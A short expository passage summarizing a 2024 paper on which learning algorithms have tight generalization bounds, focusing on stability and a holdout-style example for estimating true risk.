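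*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar et al., 2024) identifies stability as another route to tight bounds. Algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable have tight bounds, but some inductive biases make an algorithm unstable and rule them out. For example, if removing a few hundred training examples barely changes the model's true risk, an analyst can train once without them, measure the error on them, and use the result to estimate the true risk of the model trained on everything.
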